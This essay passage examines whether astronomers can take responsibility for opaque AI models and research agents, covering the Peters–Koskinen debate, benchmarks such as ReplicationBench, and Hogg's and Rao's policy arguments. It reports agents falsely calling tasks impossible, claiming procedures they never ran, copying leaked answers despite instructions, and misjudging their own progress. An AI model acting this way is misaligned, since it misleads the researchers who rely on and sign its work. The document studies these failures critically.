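### Can someone answer for a tool they don't understand?

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that "taking responsibility" can mean either knowing everything relevant about how a system works internally or, more loosely, being able to design, monitor and control the system so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Koskinen's conclusion depends on the strict reading, which Peters thinks demands too much. Parents, for example, are legally liable for the damage a three-year-old does, though they don't know what goes on in the child's brain. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, so on the strict reading they couldn't take responsibility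 even for their own conclusions.

The example of the child does not help Peters much. Paying for a broken window is different from vouching for what a child says, and a parent's promise to pay for a three-year-old's mistakes would not lead an astronomer to accept the child's report of a supernova. The example of the researcher is better. Koskinen answers that scientists have to give public reasons for a claim, which can differ from the thoughts that led to it. Peters points out that people often make up such reasons afterwards, and that software can also produce explanations afterwards.

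Reasons found after a result can still support it, as the matching orbits did for the Hubble asteroid trails. A post-hoc explanation of a network's output provides this kind of evidence only if it refers to something people can check in the sky.

Peters also worries that if nobody can be fully responsible for an opaque system, as the strict reading implies, the company that built it has an excuse when it fails. Peters would rather have developers disclose their design decisions and let independent bodies audit the systems. Koskinen replied in 2024 that developers cannot be responsible in the relevant sense and that explanation software cannot supply public reasons. Peters's *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) defends the opposite view on both points.

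Another reply, *Of opaque oracles*, cites AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists rely on it although nobody understands everything it learned. The reply argues that scientists need good evidence that a network is reliable for the task at hand and must trust the people who tested it, but don't need to trust anyone to understand its inner workings. Scientists would still depend on trust in other people, but in the tester rather than the designer. This view also fits computational reliabilism, which bases justification on a record of success.

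To rebut this reply, Koskinen would need a case where honest researchers had thoroughly tested a network on the right kind of object and their colleagues still lacked something they needed. Her best candidate is trade-offs that nobody chose. But reporting test results separately for each type of galaxy would expose the neglected red spirals, and someone could then decide whether to accept the loss. Her critics have to show that such tests are possible wherever scientists use opaque models. They are possible for the shapes of nearby galaxies, but not for the excess gamma rays from the centre of the Milky Way. An author studying those gamma rays can answer for the simulations and for saying how far the tests went, but can't vouch for the network's result.

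### What the rules require

In 2021 the astronomers Ntampaka, Ho and Nord reviewed ways to build their community's trust in machine-learning models, a step they thought developers often overlooked. Two years later, Huppenkothen and colleagues wrote a guide for authors, referees and editors. They found that astronomy papers often described their models incompletely, and they explained how to build and report models so that the results are accurate and reproducible. Both papers offer advice, so whether a missing test must be added before publication depends on the referee.

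Rules about language models are more formal. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many scientific publishers follow, holds that a language model can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work, and that authors should disclose how they used one. Once a journal adopts this guidance, its editors can reject papers that don't follow it. *Astronomy & Astrophysics*, one of the field's main journals, published its own statement on AI-assisted technologies in 2024. Observatories can set conditions too, and the Cycle 34 call for Hubble telescope proposals includes guidelines on generative AI.

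*How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) cites both documents. It came out of a March 2026 workshop at the Space Telescope Science Institute in Baltimore, which the institute organised with the European Space Agency and the Astrophysics Data System, astronomy's main literature database. The paper is meant to help groups write their own policies, which would apply only to their members.

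The committee's guidance specifies who must sign a paper and what they must disclose. Referees can't use it to decide whether a network needs a coverage test or a check for domain shift, so a paper can comply fully and still report a population average that is wrong by 90 standard errors.

Astronomers already use language models for much more than polishing English. *GenAI at INAF* (Cabras, 2026) presents a survey by Italy's national astrophysics institute and describes AI as having become an "active assistant" in solving problems, no longer just a tool for analysing data. *From Queries to Criteria* (2025) studied how at least 35 people at one research institute judged a language-model tool. Some asked for single facts that an astronomer can look up, such as the most massive known spiral galaxy. Others asked for opinions that an astronomer has no simple way to check, such as which subfields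 were most promising for new discoveries.

### Testing agents on published astrophysics

An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, writes and runs code, reads the output and decides what to do next. *MAASAI* (2026) lists several built for astronomy, including AI Cosmologist, which plans and runs analyses, and AstroGenesis, which studies blazars (galaxies whose central black holes fire jets towards the Earth). Another system, Denario, turns an idea into a finished manuscript.

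*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce published astrophysics. The team divided 20 peer-reviewed papers into 111 tasks with numerical answers, mostly working with the papers' own authors. One easy task, counting the stars in a Gaia catalogue that met four conditions, would take a person a few minutes. One of the hardest, rebuilding the method a large simulation uses to calculate gravity and then measuring its typical error, could take weeks. The agents received the data and the text of each paper with the answers removed. They had up to six hours, and an answer counted as correct if it fell within a margin the authors had set.

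| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks correct | Correct in best of several attempts | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 22% | 39% | 40 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 93% | 19% | 33% | 37 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 18% | 28% | 18 minutes |
| o3 | 76% | 16% | 31% | 5 minutes |
| o4-mini | 61% | 14% | 22% | 2 minutes |

*Selected results from Ye and colleagues, averaged over papers.*

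Every model in the table got between 20% and 25% of its completed tasks right, and the better models mainly attempted more. The scores for the best of several attempts are also less useful than they look, because picking out the best attempt depends on having the right answer, which an astronomer doing new research doesn't have.

Many agents gave up early, wrongly describing a task as impossible or too demanding for the computer. Others replaced the paper's method with a simpler one or left out a step that an expert would have known to include. Ye and colleagues say that a specialist could find these mistakes but that other readers might not. The agents also ran out of time or computer memory, or failed to read old file formats. Models that had to answer without running code scored below 9%, so guessing from memory explained little of the agents' success.

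In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) studied CMBAgent, the system behind Denario's analyses. They first set it 14 calculations with CAMB, a standard program that predicts patterns in the cosmic microwave background. The agent averaged 0.85 out of 1 with access to CAMB's documentation and 0.15 without it. Even with the documentation, it did very badly on two tasks. In one, it usually left out one setting, which made the answer wrong by a factor of about 100,000, yet the code ran without an error message. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

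They also gave CMBAgent four research problems, one of which was to fit the expansion history of the universe to observations of exploding stars. The brightness that a telescope records is proportional to

L × H₀² / f²,

where L is the star's true brightness, H₀ is the present expansion rate, and f depends on the star's redshift and the amount of dark energy. Raising H₀ by 10% has exactly the same effect as raising L by 21%, so these data can't determine H₀ unless somebody measures L in another way. According to Rawat and Flek, the agent reported a value for H₀ that merely reflected the range it had allowed, from 50 to 90. The middle of that range is 70, close to real measurements, so a reader could easily take it for one.

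Rawat and Flek criticise the agent for treating H₀ as unknown when, they say, the task didn't call for it, but the prompt they printed asks for a fit with H₀ as one of two free parameters. The agent did what it was told, but it should have warned, as a good student would, that the data couldn't provide the answer. In another problem, five attempts to weigh the dark matter around a galaxy gave results that differed by a factor of about 800, and none came with a warning that it was unphysical.

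### How current models perform

Such scores go out of date quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that an older model's result is weak evidence about how a newer one will perform. Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* tests whether agents can reproduce papers using the papers' own code. Its makers declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with improved supporting software.

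Agents still find it harder to rebuild an analysis without the original code. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 an hour and one graphics processor for each paper, and neither came close to a perfect score. Papers that applied AI to a science were generally harder to replicate than papers about machine learning, perhaps because they require expertise in more than one field. In August 2026, Terminal-Bench published a test of scientific workflows in which Claude Fable 5 completed 33.3% of the tasks in the mathematical sciences and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 31.4%. Claude Opus 5 did better than both in the other fields. Stronger models have come out since.

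The quality of an AI system's research also depends only partly on which model it uses. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on open problems for six days. Experts rejected both of its papers. Another system, ScientistTwo, used the same model for its coding and experiments, and reviewers judged its papers about as good as accepted conference papers.

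Training on astronomy does not necessarily help. *ASTRA* (2026) tested a small language model with extra training in the subject, but the model failed to coordinate the steps of an analysis, so it never used its knowledge of physics. *Stargazer* (2026) uses a more realistic test than exam questions. Agents receive noisy measurements of a star's motion and must work out how many planets orbit the star and what their orbits look like.

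### When the report differs from the work

A galaxy classifier applies a fixed rule where an astronomer decides to use it, but an agent chooses which data to discard, which model to fit and when to stop. If an agent tries 20 independent analyses of data that contain no real effect, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the paper describes only the analysis that seemed to find an effect, readers will think the risk was 5%. People also report results selectively, but an agent can run all 20 analyses in an afternoon, and the person who signs the paper may never learn of the other 19.

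Ye and colleagues found that agents occasionally claimed to have obtained a result by a procedure they had not carried out, such as "visual inspection". When the researchers left the answers in the papers, some agents copied them after several failed attempts, although they had been told not to. This raised their scores by 15 to 20 percentage points or more. Automated monitors caught most of the cheating, and it disappeared from the final tests after the team improved the instructions and hid the answers properly.

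*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) measured how well agents judge their own progress, using records of 119 earlier runs in machine learning and chip design. In experiments that tried to speed up the training of a language model, only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements beat the best result so far, yet later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. In the chip-design tasks, 29% of the supposed improvements were real, compared with 20% of the results that agents had read as no improvement, so the agents' judgments carried little information. A project like this can go wrong without anyone inventing data, because an early mistake becomes the starting point for the next step, and the final report may still describe steady progress.

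A program can check an AI-written proof, but no program can decide whether an analysis suits the question it is meant to answer. An astronomer can still ask for the agent's complete record, rerun its code and count the analyses it tried. Although this takes time, it lets the astronomer answer for the work in Peters's looser sense.

### Hogg's case against two simple policies

In *Why do we do astrophysics?* (February 2026), Hogg asks what language models should be allowed to do in the field. Hogg, who also wrote with Villar about the uses of machine learning, assumes that language models will eventually analyze data as well as people do. Sokol's *Science* article *The Last Astronomers* (2026) reports that other astrophysicists discussed the same change at a meeting in Massachusetts that April.

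Hogg argues that astrophysical knowledge is in the literature. Someone who wants to know the structure of a neutron star consults papers, and a measurement that nobody publishes does not become part of the subject. Authors must therefore be able to take responsibility for a paper and explain later why they did what they did. A language model can do neither, but the people who wrote shared software can do both, and Hogg points out that they have "careers and reputations and relationships on the line".

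Mistakes in astrophysics can also last a long time. If biologists are wrong about a protein, a drug based on their work will fail. Apart from the search for dangerous asteroids, Hogg can think of no practical use of astronomical results that would test them in this way. Doboszewski and Elder call astronomy low-stakes because its errors seldom hurt anyone, but this also means fewer people will discover them.

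The first policy that Hogg rejects, "let-them-cook", would allow language models to design, carry out and write up as much research as they can. Hogg estimates that a model can finish a project about 100,000 times as fast as a team of people, and that American astronomers have enough computers to run about 10,000 copies. Together, the copies could produce papers up to a billion times as fast as one person. Authors have a duty to read and cite relevant work, and they couldn't keep up. Even if all the papers were correct, Hogg thinks astrophysics would die, because people become astrophysicists by doing research, not by reading about it.

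The figure of a billion is much too high as a forecast. Hogg concedes that there may not be a billion good ideas a year, and Ting and colleagues note that the supply of new observations is the main limit on progress in astronomy. But a far smaller increase could overwhelm the people who check papers. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 papers submitted are seriously wrong, and referees catch 70 of them and miss 30. If both numbers triple and hurried referees catch only 30% of the bad papers, 210 will get through, seven times as many as before.

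Hogg also objects that language models rarely give the same answer twice and that companies keep changing them. This matters less if the agent produces a program. Another astronomer can run the published code and get the same numbers, even if the agent would write different code tomorrow. The objection is stronger when the model does part of the analysis itself, for instance by picking out galaxies that look disturbed.

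The other policy, "ban-and-punish", would outlaw language models for all but menial tasks. Hogg thinks enforcing it would take a lot of effort, since machine-written work is becoming harder to recognise. It would also restrict academic freedom and waste public money wherever a model could do the same work more efficiently.

Hogg passes on two suggestions from colleagues but doesn't offer a complete alternative. One is to ask of a language model only what one would ask of a colleague who isn't a co-author, such as help speeding up code but not writing the introduction. The other is not to give readers a text that took less time to write than to read. Hogg most firmly recommends disclosing the use of a model, possibly including every exchange with it. Disclosure would let others check the work, but it doesn't make the person who signs a paper able to defend it. An author who has only read an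 agent's final draft is responsible for work that the agent largely did.

### Rao's more hopeful answer

Rao (2026) responded to Hogg in September with *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models*. Rao starts from two deliberately extreme assumptions: that astrophysicists now write papers instead of doing astrophysics, and that AI can write papers but can't do astrophysics. If both are true, Rao argues, a flood of machine-written papers would be good for the field, because paper counts would become pointless as a measure of researchers and people would return to thinking about the universe.

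Rao models this by assigning each paper a quality q. The number of papers falls steeply as q rises, and AI can write any paper below some limit. If the number of papers at a given quality is proportional to 1/q³, and the limit is five times the lowest publishable quality, then AI could not write only 4% of today's papers. Rao accepts that the limit will rise but assumes that there will always be a level of quality that only people can reach.

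Rao acknowledges that the evidence for that assumption is thin. The assumption rests on the idea that human creativity, which took millions of years to evolve, may be hard to reproduce in a computer. The AI-found proofs of 2026 make a permanent limit less plausible, though proving a theorem is a different task from explaining a quasar. Rao also uses a single-author paper on the X-ray source Cygnus X-3 to illustrate how AI can replace the students and junior researchers who usually do the calculations, but its author thanked the chatbots only for help with editing and formatting.

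Rao expects postdoctoral jobs to disappear and PhD students to learn their trade after being hired as astrophysicists. To replace publication counts, Rao suggests open peer review, in which named readers rate papers and build up ratings of their own, a little like those of chess players. Named reviewers would at least be answerable for their judgements, but they would also need to recognise a bad analysis. Astronomers now acquire that skill largely through the routine work that Rao would hand to machines. The need for future referees is therefore also a practical reason for Hogg's view that students are there to learn, not to supply labour.

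### Cheap papers and the choice of questions

Ting and colleagues share the concern that passable papers could flood the literature and hide the important ones. They also raise the less familiar problem that AI may change which questions astronomers ask without anyone having decided that the new questions are better. Astronomers have always had more ideas than time, so they choose partly by how much work each idea would take. If AI makes some kinds of work much faster, they may choose differently.

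Suppose one project is worth 10 units of knowledge and takes ten months of observing and two of analysis, while another is worth 2 units and takes three months of analysis using old data. The first yields 0.83 units a month and the second 0.67, so a sensible astronomer chooses the first. If AI makes analysis ten times as fast, the first yields 0.98 units a month and the second 6.7. The second is now the better use of time, and for a while everyone gains. But if most astronomers make the same choice, fewer will propose new observations or learn how to design them, and the supply of new data that both kinds of project depend on will shrink.

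So far the evidence concerns how people write papers more than what they choose to study. Hogg cites signs that a large and growing share of academic papers contain text from language models, and also cites a published astrophysics project in which a model wrote the paper. Ting and colleagues cite research suggesting that reviewers may give lower ratings in some respects to proposals and papers with a lot of AI-generated content. This could mean that reviewers still recognise a lack of insight, or that they mark down anything that seems machine-written.

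Neither finding shows whether easier analysis is changing the questions astronomers ask. To find out, they could compare the balance between telescope proposals and archive-based papers before and after agents became common, and check whether it shifted more than the growth of the archives would explain.
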